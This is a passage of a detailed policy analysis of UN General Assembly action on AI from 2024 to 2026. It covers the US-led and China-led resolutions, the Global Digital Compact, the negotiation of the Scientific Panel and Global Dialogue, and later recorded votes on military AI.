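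UN records show that the US-led resolution had 123 co-sponsors, counting the United States. The draft of 11 March listed 55 sponsors, including the United States. The UN's list of later sponsors has 71 names, but three of them (Djibouti, North Macedonia and Sierra Leone) were already on the draft, leaving 68 new sponsors. The National also gave a total of 123, and Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, put it at more than 120. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) counted 123 countries besides the United States, which is one too many. China signed on at the last minute, as Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) noted. Russia let the text pass but never sponsored it.

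More than half of the sponsors signed after the outcome was clear. The Associated Press reported that every member state accepted the draft more than a week before the General Assembly adopted it on 21 March. On 14 March, the United States and its early partners still publicly urged other governments to add their names, in the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2024). Washington did not need these signatures to pass the resolution, so it must have wanted them for another reason.

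### What the March resolution asks of a developer state

Each operative paragraph of a resolution opens with a verb that shows how strongly the Assembly is pressing. "Encourages" is mild, while "calls upon" and "urges" are more insistent. "Resolves" sounds the firmest, but it expresses the Assembly's own determination and may not ask any particular government to act. None of these verbs makes a recommendation binding, but delegates still bargain over them because a government that accepts "calls upon" instead of "encourages" has accepted a more direct request.

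Resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), resolves in its first paragraph to bridge digital divides between and within countries, and in its second to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. It defines such AI as reliable, explainable, ethical and respectful of human rights, among other qualities, but gives no way to measure any of them. The second paragraph adds that the standard should "promote, not hinder, digital transformation" and fair access to the benefits, which a company could quote to oppose a delay proposed for safety reasons.

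In two of the next paragraphs, the Assembly encourages states to develop regulatory approaches that leave room for innovation, and calls upon them to help developing countries. The call for help has seven sub-paragraphs, which cover infrastructure, research money, computing resources and the transfer of technology. Technology is to be transferred "on mutually agreed terms", so its owner can set a price or refuse. Sullivan said that the resolution "squarely addresses the priorities of many developing countries", and the length of this part supports his claim.

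In paragraph 5, the strongest restraint, the Assembly calls upon states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. As written, this could rule out some forms of mass surveillance. But it covers only the use of a system, and a developer could train and release a dangerous model without using it in the paragraph's sense. Each government also judges for itself whether its own systems meet the standard.

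Most of the safety measures are in paragraph 6, which has 17 sub-paragraphs. They range from testing and physical security to watermarks, human oversight and ways for outsiders to report flaws and incidents after release. Together they cover a system's whole life cycle, which the Assembly defines as running from "pre-design" to decommissioning. Most of the list would be familiar to a safety regulator, but it gives no indication of which models need tests, who should run them or what result should stop a release.

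The wording is also very soft. Paragraph 6 encourages states to promote safe AI "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities. Sub-paragraph (b) says they can do this by "encouraging effective measures" to test systems and reduce their risks before deployment. The resolution therefore doesn't require testing, and governments can decide when it is appropriate to encourage it. Biden's order already required some American developers to report their test results, so US policy was already more demanding than the resolution.

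### China's resolution

China then drafted a resolution on capacity-building. *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes four rounds of consultations with member states as well as bilateral talks. The draft of 25 June had 28 sponsors, including Cuba, Iran, Nigeria and Pakistan but no Western government. By the time the resolution was adopted on 1 July, the UN record of the draft listed 143 sponsors, including the United States, Britain and Russia. The resolution was adopted without a vote, so Xinhua's figure of more than 140 countries "saying yes" refers to sponsors.

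The two sponsor lists have 104 states in common. Another 39 states, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, sponsored only the Chinese text, and 19 sponsored only the American one. India is the largest of those 19, and five of them have diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing. Some governments evidently saw sponsorship as a matter of allegiance, but most did not. Developing countries had little reason to choose, since both drafts offered help.

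UN General Assembly Resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is shorter and narrower than its predecessor. The table compares the requests in the two resolutions on the points that matter most to a state that develops advanced AI.

| Subject | March, US-led (78/265) | July, China-led (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital divides | Resolves to bridge them | Resolves to bridge them |
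| Aid to developing countries | Calls upon states to provide it | Encourages states and others to increase it |
| Testing before release | Encourages states to encourage it | No clause |
| Reports of flaws and incidents | Encourages states to encourage them | No clause |
| AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Calls upon states to stop using it | Emphasises respect for human rights, with no request to stop |
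| Open, non-discriminatory business environment | Recognises a need to collaborate on it | Calls upon the international community to provide it |
| Open-source AI | Encourages research on its benefits and risks | Encourages states to consider its benefits and risks |
| Limits on developing advanced models | No clause | No clause |

Somewhat surprisingly, the Chinese text uses the weaker verb for money, although its whole subject is help for developing countries. China may have had its own budget in mind, since paragraph 5 encourages cooperation from developed countries and from "developing countries in a position to do so", a group that plainly includes China. The resolution also provided no new UN funds. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to produce a report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties that developing countries face.

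The July resolution covers risk in less detail than the March one. Its preamble repeats that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy, and warns that improper or malicious use could bring "potential risks and challenges". The March preamble named some of the dangers, including discrimination, accidents and threats from malicious actors. Carlos Correa, head of the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, described the July resolution in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* (2024) as calling for robust frameworks against misuse such as cyberattacks. The resolution contains no such call. It better supports Correa's emphasis on open models, which a country without large AI companies can adapt for itself, and on the paragraph about the business environment.

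### The business-environment clause and American export controls

Paragraph 6 of the China-led resolution calls upon the international community to provide a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI throughout its life cycle. The US-led resolution of March contained almost the same phrase, but in it the Assembly only recognised "the need for increased collaboration" to create such an environment. China therefore reused wording the United States had accepted, but with a more demanding verb. The phrase may have been one of China's edits to the March draft, though the officials who briefed reporters did not say so.

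The clause mattered to China because of American export controls. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading supplier, had designed to stay just within the first limits. On 21 June 2024 the US Treasury proposed to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing.

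Ten days later the Assembly adopted China's resolution, and Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, spoke to reporters the same day. *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024) reports that Fu thanked the United States for its positive role and then attacked the Treasury's proposal. Applying China's new clause to the United States, he said that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, and he called on Washington to lift what China considered sanctions.

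The United States could still sponsor the text at little risk. The clause addresses the whole "international community", does not define discrimination, and does not mention chips, export licences or investment. In a preambular paragraph, the Assembly expresses concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. This may be a softened complaint about unilateral sanctions, but Washington considers its controls lawful. It also justifies them largely by the danger that China's armed forces will use the chips, and neither resolution covers military matters.

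### What the two texts leave out

The March resolution excludes military AI in its definition, which covers only systems "in the non-military domain". The July resolution states that it "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes. Neither resolution defines where the military domain begins. The same chip can train a translation model or guide a weapon, and an army can adapt a general-purpose model that a company built for office work. In practice, the government that owns or hosts the system decides whether the resolutions apply.

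Leaving weapons out probably made consensus much easier, and both developer states had other places to discuss them. The United States was seeking support for a political declaration on the military use of AI, which it had drafted alone and which 54 countries had endorsed, according to the legal note. Fu said that China was taking part in talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons and broadly supported the idea of a separate Assembly resolution on military AI. The exclusion therefore does not show that the two governments refused to discuss the subject, though it left some of the most dangerous uses of AI out of the majority's first texts on the technology.

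Civilian AI can also cause a catastrophe, but neither resolution mentions that possibility or refers to engineered diseases, the loss of human control over AI or harm on the scale of a whole society. The March text comes closest. It mentions accidents and malicious actors, and one sub-paragraph encourages sharing information on risks, including those of "advanced" systems.

American officials did use stronger language elsewhere. The American representative spoke of "existential challenges" when introducing the draft, according to the United Nations summary *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. Vice President Kamala Harris welcomed its adoption with a statement that referred to "catastrophic risks to all of humanity". The Bletchley Declaration, which China had also signed, warned of catastrophic harm as well. The Assembly thus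 described the danger more mildly than the smaller group at Bletchley had. One likely reason is that both resolutions presented AI as a means to reach the UN's development goals for 2030, and a warning that the technology might kill very large numbers of people would have fit poorly in a plan to spread it.

### Was the majority's endorsement worth anything?

On one reading, the United States and China competed for the majority's approval, so it must have had some value to them. Their diplomacy on both drafts supports this reading. American diplomats spent hundreds of hours on a non-binding text, accepted edits from Cuba and kept collecting signatures after securing consensus. Chinese diplomats held their own rounds of talks soon afterwards. Bloomberg called the contest a "tug of war", and *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly* (Razdan,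 2024) described the July adoption as a diplomatic win for Beijing. Xinhua presented the resolution as embodying an AI governance plan that President Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023. In September the state newspaper China Daily was still publicising it in a commentary, *Two positive signals from China-proposed resolution on international AI cooperation* (Vox South, 2024).

If its approval had value, the majority could ask for something in return. It seems to have obtained attention to development, first in seven sub-paragraphs on aid in the American text and then in a whole resolution from China. This is a real gain for countries that smaller meetings had left out, but it requires little of the developer states because the texts set no sums or deadlines.

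The other reading is that both resolutions passed without a vote because they required no change from the states that develop advanced AI. The wording supports this on almost every point that concerns risk. The United States already had a stricter reporting rule at home, and China had regulated generative AI since 2023, with strict limits on political content. The testing clause let each government follow its own approach. Bloomberg judged the July text "largely symbolic". This reading does not explain as well why both governments made such an effort, since diplomats do not usually spend three months arguing over wording that no government values.

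What the two governments did after July 2024 gives each reading some support. In September the US State Department and eight American companies announced a partnership worth more than $100 million to spread the benefits of AI in developing countries. The same month China published an action plan for AI capacity-building, in which it promised training programmes, and in December China and Zambia launched a group of friendly states at the UN to work on capacity-building. These steps match what the Assembly had asked for. Rivalry between the two governments might have produced something similar anyway, but the resolutions gave both of them an audience and a common theme.

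On trade, neither country changed course. The Treasury completed its investment rule in October 2024, and in December the Commerce Department added controls on memory chips and chip-making equipment. China responded a day later by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics and weapons. Both the controls and the ban are hard to reconcile with an open and non-discriminatory business environment. In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with a rule that would have limited the number of advanced chips most countries could import, including many that had sponsored the American resolution. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, before companies had to comply.

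The record on safety is more mixed. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test their new models before release, the kind of measure that paragraph 6 encourages. But the institute came out of Biden's 2023 policy, and leading companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight months before the Assembly acted. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That restraint addressed a grave risk, but they agreed to it in a private meeting, on a military question that both resolutions had excluded.

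President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report safety tests. Ten months earlier, 123 states had sponsored a resolution modelled on the order. A co-sponsor that wanted to object to the revocation would have found little in the resolution to cite, because it encouraged testing only where a government considered it appropriate. A year after the revocation, the administration also opposed the Assembly's choice of scientific experts, as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

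## September 2024 to August 2025: from the Global Digital Compact to a panel and a dialogue

The two resolutions of 2024 made recommendations but assigned nobody to follow them up. Over the next 14 months the General Assembly agreed to create two bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments, and then negotiated what each could do. Another recommendation would have had little effect on the United States and China, but a standing body can publish unwelcome findings every year, so both countries had more reason to care about its terms.

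### The advisory body and the 118 countries

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, formed a High-level Advisory Body on AI with members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted the countries that had joined each of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

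The sample consisted of the 2019 OECD and G20 AI principles, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Forty-eight of the 54 African states took part in none of these, along with 44 of the 54 states in the Asia-Pacific group and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Every state in the Western group took part in at least one.

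These numbers partly reflect the choice of initiatives. The G7 has seven member states, so no more than seven countries could have joined everything on the list. The count also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the two Assembly resolutions, which were open to nearly every country. The figure of 118 is harder to explain this way, because signing just one text would have taken a country out of it. But most of these texts were non-binding, and joining them would not have given a country any control over how American or Chinese companies release their models.

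The Advisory Body made seven recommendations. It wanted a scientific panel that would survey AI's capabilities and risks every year, publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and issue extra reports when new risks emerged. It also wanted a twice-yearly policy dialogue where states could voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. The other five were an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data, and an AI office in the UN Secretariat.

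The experts did not recommend an agency with powers of inspection. They wrote that AI might one day require monitoring, verification and enforcement, but preferred a light structure for the time being because large institutions are hard to build. The official proposals therefore lacked the strongest tools for restraining a developer state even before governments began to negotiate over them.

### What survived in the Global Digital Compact

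The Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader agreement on peace, development and reform of the UN. Governments had been negotiating the Compact since the spring. The Advisory Body published its final report only days before adoption, so its interim report of December 2023 probably had more influence on the text.

The panel and the dialogue were the only new institutions in the Compact. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the paragraphs in which governments committed to establish the Scientific Panel "within the United Nations", with balanced geographic representation, and to start a Global Dialogue open to governments and other interested parties. The Compact left the size of the Panel, the choice of its members and the powers of both bodies to later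 negotiation.

The five other proposals shrank or disappeared. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on voluntary ways of paying for capacity-building instead of creating a fund, and called on existing standards organisations to work together instead of setting up a standards exchange. A UN working group on data governance replaced the data framework, and general promises of partnership replaced the training network. The AI office became part of a wider Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) reports that this wider office had secured only a handful of posts by September 2025.

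The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* has five objectives, the first of which is closing digital divides and the last of which is better governance of AI. States promise to help developing countries acquire and govern AI, to make their different rules more compatible, and to promote transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight". The Compact also calls on technology companies to build safeguards into the training of models, but in a passage about hate speech and other harmful content. It doesn't ask any government to require tests before release, and it excludes military AI, as the resolutions of March and July 2024 had done.

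### The vote on Russia's amendment

The Compact nearly failed on the day of its adoption because Russia objected to the Pact it was attached to. Sergey Vershinin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, asked the Assembly to postpone the decision and then proposed an amendment. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2024) lists Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. According to the United Nations account, the amendment would have barred intervention in any issue of national sovereignty and given priority to talks between governments, reducing the role of companies and civil society.

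A government could have cited such a clause whenever a UN body commented on its domestic AI rules. The legal effect would have been small because the UN Charter already protects domestic jurisdiction, but the amendment might have discouraged a new panel from examining what particular states allow their companies to do.

The Republic of Congo, speaking for the 54 members of the African Group, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and Mexico supported the motion, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision*. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, blocking the amendment. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, the seven votes against came from Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, North Korea, Syria, Sudan and Iran. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote, and Russia dissociated itself from the consensus.

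The Armenian news site 1lurer (2024) wrongly lists the seven states as having voted against the Pact. There was no vote on the Pact, and the 143 states had supported only a procedural motion. The same report names China among the abstentions. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that China had promoted strict sovereignty and non-interference in the talks on the Compact. China therefore had some sympathy with the amendment's principles, but it didn't vote with Russia against the African Group, whose members it courts on technology.

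The episode is the clearest case in this period of a majority defeating a powerful state. But Russia is not one of the states that develop advanced AI, and the majority was defending a text that both the United States and China were willing to accept.

### Eight months of drafts

In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked ambassadors Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica to lead the negotiation on the two bodies, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The first consultation took place on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' official timeline, *AI Panel and Dialogue*. President Trump took office three days later, so the Biden administration, which had accepted the Compact, had almost no part in the negotiation.

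The early papers were ambitious. In February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) proposed that the Panel do horizon scanning and give early warnings about fast-moving AI technologies. The first full draft, in March, provided for two committees, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) by CADE, a civil-society project that followed the talks. The Secretary-General would choose 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect 40 advisers.

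In May the two ambassadors replaced this arrangement with a single panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes two additions that would have given states more control. A Plenary on AI, a subsidiary body of the Assembly, would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and elect half of the committee that appointed the Panel's members. Whenever the Dialogue met in New York, its co-chairs would have prepared a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt.

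The second revision, in June, no longer included either addition. The table compares that revision with the next two and the final resolution. Its sources are the drafts, beginning with the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, and the adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

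| Subject | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Resolution 79/325, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel size and selection | 40 experts; the Secretary-General proposes a "closed list" and the Assembly appoints | 40; the list is no longer "closed"; at most two of one nationality | 40; at most two from one institution, with no nationality limit | 40; at most two of one nationality or from one institution |
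| Military scope | Notes that the Compact covers the non-military domain | The resolution "does not touch" military AI | The exclusion also covers the work of the Panel and the Dialogue | As in the fourth revision |
| Funding | Existing resources and voluntary gifts | The same, but donors' gifts must be public | As in the third revision | As in the third revision |
| Panel's reports | "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
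| What the Dialogue may conclude | A co-chairs' summary, then a chapter on AI in the Compact's review | A summary, then a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance | A summary, then a declaration negotiated by governments | A summary, then consultations on "common understandings" |

The last row changed most. A resolution on AI governance would have been a new Assembly decision, which a majority could have filled with requests to developer states. A declaration would still have required governments to agree on a document. The final text keeps the aim of agreement but doesn't say what form it should take, and it replaces "negotiations" with "consultations". The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, are to hold the consultations and pass the result to the Compact's review.

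Although the proposals that would have committed governments to a common position became weaker after June, other changes made the bodies stronger. The third revision required candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, which the second had only encouraged. It also allowed the Panel to set up working groups and raised its exchanges with the Assembly from one a year to up to two.

### Who asked for what

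The talks were informal, and the published drafts don't show who proposed each change. In their letter accompanying the second revision, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) say only that they used member states' edits and added "bridging proposals" where delegations disagreed. The best evidence of what individual governments demanded comes from observers' reports in June and from the statements governments made when the Assembly adopted the text.

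The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of developing countries, wanted more control for governments and more help for developing countries. In June, *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital, reported that the Group could not support the second revision and was asking for more help for developing countries with their own AI policies and laws. The third revision came a week later and met some of these demands. It added support for high-performance computing and related skills, made open-source software and open models a topic for the Dialogue, and introduced the separate resolution on AI governance.

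Iran later gave a fuller list of the Group's demands at the August meeting. According to the UN's automatic transcript, its representative complained that others had largely disregarded requests for a plenary mechanism to engage with the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships for developing countries. The complaint seems fair for the negotiated outcome and the fellowships. The Group did better on nominations than Iran suggested, because the final text gave "due consideration" to candidates put forward by member states, restoring wording that the fourth revision had dropped.

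CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the proposed resolution on AI governance became contentious. The United States very probably opposed it. Even after the text had been reduced to "common understandings", the American representative told the Assembly that agreeing on them was unnecessary and would hinder frank discussion in the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital also wanted the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated among states, because it feared that companies, researchers and campaigners would lose their place. The European Union's priorities were an independent panel and a dialogue open to all of these groups. The United States was thus not alone in resisting a state-run process, though the others had different reasons.

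Russia defended the exclusion of military AI in its August statement, arguing that the UN talks on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission already covered the most important questions. That doesn't prove Russia asked for the stricter wording, since all the main powers had an interest in it. There is also no public evidence of who asked for "non-prescriptive", which first appears in the second revision, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025).

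The two ambassadors tried to close the talks on 17 July with a second letter (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025), which placed the fourth revision under a silence procedure. The draft would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A delegation evidently did, because the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) links to a fifth revision dated 1 August. The weaker wording on common understandings came after the deadline, so the objection may well have concerned that paragraph.

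### What the design lets the two bodies do

The resolution gives the Panel 40 members who serve for three years in their personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. The United States voted against the list in February 2026 and lost by 117 to 2, according to Newsday. Members must declare their conflicts of interest. The only employees the resolution excludes are those of the UN system, so it doesn't bar people who work for AI companies.

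The limit of two members per nationality allows at most two Americans and two Chinese among the 40, although their countries produce most of the notable models. This makes it hard for either country to dominate the Panel and gives the Panel a better claim to represent everyone, but it also reduces the number of members with inside knowledge of a leading company's work. The Panel can still get such knowledge, because an Indian or Canadian member may work in California and the Panel may consult outside experts. Britain said it understood the limit purely as a tool for geographic balance that gave no country a right to seats.

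The Panel must synthesise and analyse existing research. It has no right to test a model, inspect a data centre or see a company's internal safety results. When a company keeps a dangerous capability secret, the Panel can report only that outsiders lack the evidence. That could still be useful, because if the Panel listed what companies refuse to disclose, other governments would know what to ask for. The United States or China would still decide whether the companies had to disclose it.

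The panel must also keep its yearly summary report "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The experts can write that tests before release catch certain failures, or that voluntary reporting leaves gaps, but they cannot tell the United States to make testing compulsory. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works under nearly the same formula, and governments have still used its findings to set targets in treaties.

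Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which lets a reluctant state soften a sentence but also makes it harder for that state to disown the result. Resolution 79/325 includes no such step for the AI panel. This gives the Panel an advantage over the IPCC because the United States and China cannot edit its findings, although neither country has endorsed them.

A yearly report is slow for a technology whose leading models change several times a year. The Advisory Body had proposed extra reports on new risks, and the February paper had mentioned early warnings, but neither is in the resolution. The Panel may issue "thematic briefs as it deems necessary", although the wording makes these part of the annual summary. A bold panel could read this as permission to publish a warning between annual reports, but a government that disliked the warning could object that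 the Panel had exceeded its mandate.

The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside another UN event. A normal UN working day has about six hours of meetings, so dividing two days equally among the 193 member states would give each less than four minutes and leave no time for the Panel, companies or campaigners. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of seven topics, which also include capacity-building and open-source software. The Advisory Body's idea that states might share reports of serious incidents is not on the list.

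Each Dialogue ends in a summary that its two co-chairs write, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs can record that many delegations called for tests before release. Because no government has to approve the summary, a developer state can't block it, but also can't be held to it a year later. The resolution does not oblige the United States or China to attend the Dialogue or to reply to the Panel's report.

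Money is the tightest limit on both bodies. The Secretary-General must support them "within existing resources and mandates", with help from voluntary donors. At the August meeting, the Secretariat estimated the extra cost at $12,800 for 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026. The estimate excluded travel and any meetings whose format was still undecided, so the real cost will be higher. The Secretariat also warned that its ability to carry out the mandate would depend on available cash. The UN was then cutting staff, and the United States was cutting its contributions.

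Voluntary gifts could fill part of the gap, but they could also weaken the panel's independence. Chatham House reported that the UN office supporting the bodies would apparently depend on direct funding that might include money from technology firms. The resolution requires donors' contributions to be public, which helps, but a donor could still withdraw after a critical report. A panel that depends on companies, or on the governments that host them, has a reason to be careful about criticizing either.

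Finally, the Assembly "may" decide whether the arrangements continue when it reviews the Compact at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. Opponents can then seek a majority for closure, before the first members' terms have ended, and supporters can seek one for a stronger mandate.

### An adoption without a vote, and some objections

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The UN press release on the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, quotes the Group of 77 and the European Union, both of which welcomed the result. It leaves out the sharpest statements on the AI text, so someone who read only the press release would think support was much warmer than it was.

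Argentina dissociated itself from the whole resolution. The European Union said the process had been tougher than expected and that it was "not entirely satisfied". The United States thanked the two ambassadors for bringing the text to consensus, but rejected attempts by global bodies to exert undue influence over AI governance. It described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process and dissociated itself from references to gender and to the UN's development goals. China welcomed both bodies, hoped they would start work soon, and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a month earlier.

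Later in the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Since American diplomats were willing to stand alone over a text they considered merely wasteful, their decision not to force a vote on the AI text suggests that they found its final wording tolerable.

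Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* goes further and credits the resolution to the United States, with 123 co-sponsors, which roughly describes the resolution of March 2024. The UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists the President of the Assembly as its submitter. The mistake matters because it implies that the leading developer state asked for these institutions, when it accepted them with open reluctance.

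### Whether consensus was worth the price

Supporters of the compromise can point to the two institutions it produced. Mishra and Manger, one of whom works on AI governance at the German foreign ministry, praise the resolution for its explicit mandates, dates and outputs, which most consensus texts lack. They also value a forum that puts more than 100 countries, previously outside the main talks, on an equal footing. Chatham House is more sceptical, but notes that the bodies were deliberately designed with caution to survive a race between great powers, and that non-binding norms can still have influence.

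On this view, the weak wording was worth accepting to get every state's agreement. A body that every state has accepted is harder to dismiss as one bloc's project, and its mandate can grow. Nobody could have forced the United States or China to obey a stronger mandate.

The opposing view is that the majority made concessions to win American consent and got very little of it. Every provision that would have committed governments to a negotiated position on AI disappeared or became vaguer, and the United States still objected to what remained. Chatham House judged the new mechanisms "mostly powerless", citing their lack of money and enforcement and the rivalry between the United States and China. The consensus also lasted only until the vote on the Panel's members.

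This criticism is right about the negotiated outcome, but it overstates how much pressure on developers the earlier drafts contained. None of them would have required the United States or China to test models, limit development or open companies to inspection. The bargaining was mostly about who would control the new bodies and how much help developing countries would get. The main loss that bore directly on risk was the early-warning function, which had been removed before the Group of 77 rejected the second revision in June. Iran's list of disregarded demands doesn't include it.

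The majority could have created the same two bodies by vote, but it is less clear that it could have created much stronger ones. The Group of 77 wanted a process run by states, while the European Union and Britain wanted independent scientists and a dialogue open to outsiders. Developing countries alone might have had enough votes to create a Plenary on AI with power over appointments, but they would probably have lacked the European support that later left the United States almost isolated on the choice of experts.

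## From consensus to recorded votes, September 2025 to February 2026

In August 2025 the United States let the General Assembly create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote. Four weeks later a senior White House official publicly rejected global governance of AI. The United States then voted against three texts on military AI in December and against appointing the Panel's members in February 2026, while China voted against none of them.

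### The American rejection of September 2025

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, set out the new US position on 24 September in a Security Council debate on AI. Axios (2025) quoted him as saying that the United States totally rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The UN's summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, has "centralized control in global governance", a narrower objection that would leave room for looser arrangements. American diplomats repeated the wording with "and" a month later in the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), so they probably meant the broader objection.

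Kratsios also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he said endanger progress. Earlier in the same debate, Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the Panel, had told the Council that scientists still don't know how to design AI that will not harm people. They disagreed about whether AI posed a danger that needed governing, as well as about who should govern it.

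The speech followed the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the plan's criticism of "burdensome regulations" and its preference for cooperation among "likeminded nations". According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the plan also aimed to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. The Biden administration had competed with China inside the Assembly in 2024, but Kratsios wanted such bodies to do less.

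This broke with President Trump's first term, when the United States endorsed the OECD's AI principles and helped found the Global Partnership on AI. But the United States remained open to some international projects involving AI. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

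The UN launched the Dialogue on 25 September. The American government stayed away, but Microsoft and Meta took part. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for investment to close gaps in capacity, while Meta recommended the American plan to other countries. China supported the Dialogue and had used the Council debate to attack "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. As in July 2024, its complaint was about access to technology. CSIS judged that the American rejection substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, because it is difficult to govern a technology without the country that leads in it.

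### Autonomous weapons

The mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue exclude military AI, so the Assembly dealt with it through the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Assembly comes closer to asking developer states to give something up in its texts on military AI than in its other AI texts, because an army that accepts a limit on a weapon loses an option that its rivals may keep.

The table shows the main texts. The figures are from the full Assembly except where marked. The last column lists the permanent members of the Security Council that voted against each one.

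| Subject and date | What the Assembly asked for | For–against–abstaining | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Governments' views and a report by the Secretary-General | 152–4–11 | Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Talks in New York open to every state | 166–3–15 | Russia |
| Military AI, November 2024 | Efforts at all levels to address its opportunities and risks | 165–2–6 (committee) | Russia |
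| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Completion of the elements of an agreement, with a view to negotiations | 164–6–7 | Russia, United States |
| Military AI, December 2025 | Informal exchanges in Geneva | 167–5–5 | Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Human control over nuclear command systems | 118–9–44 | Britain, France, Russia, United States |

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, wrote that a handful of major military powers had exploited this rule to block proposals for negotiations.

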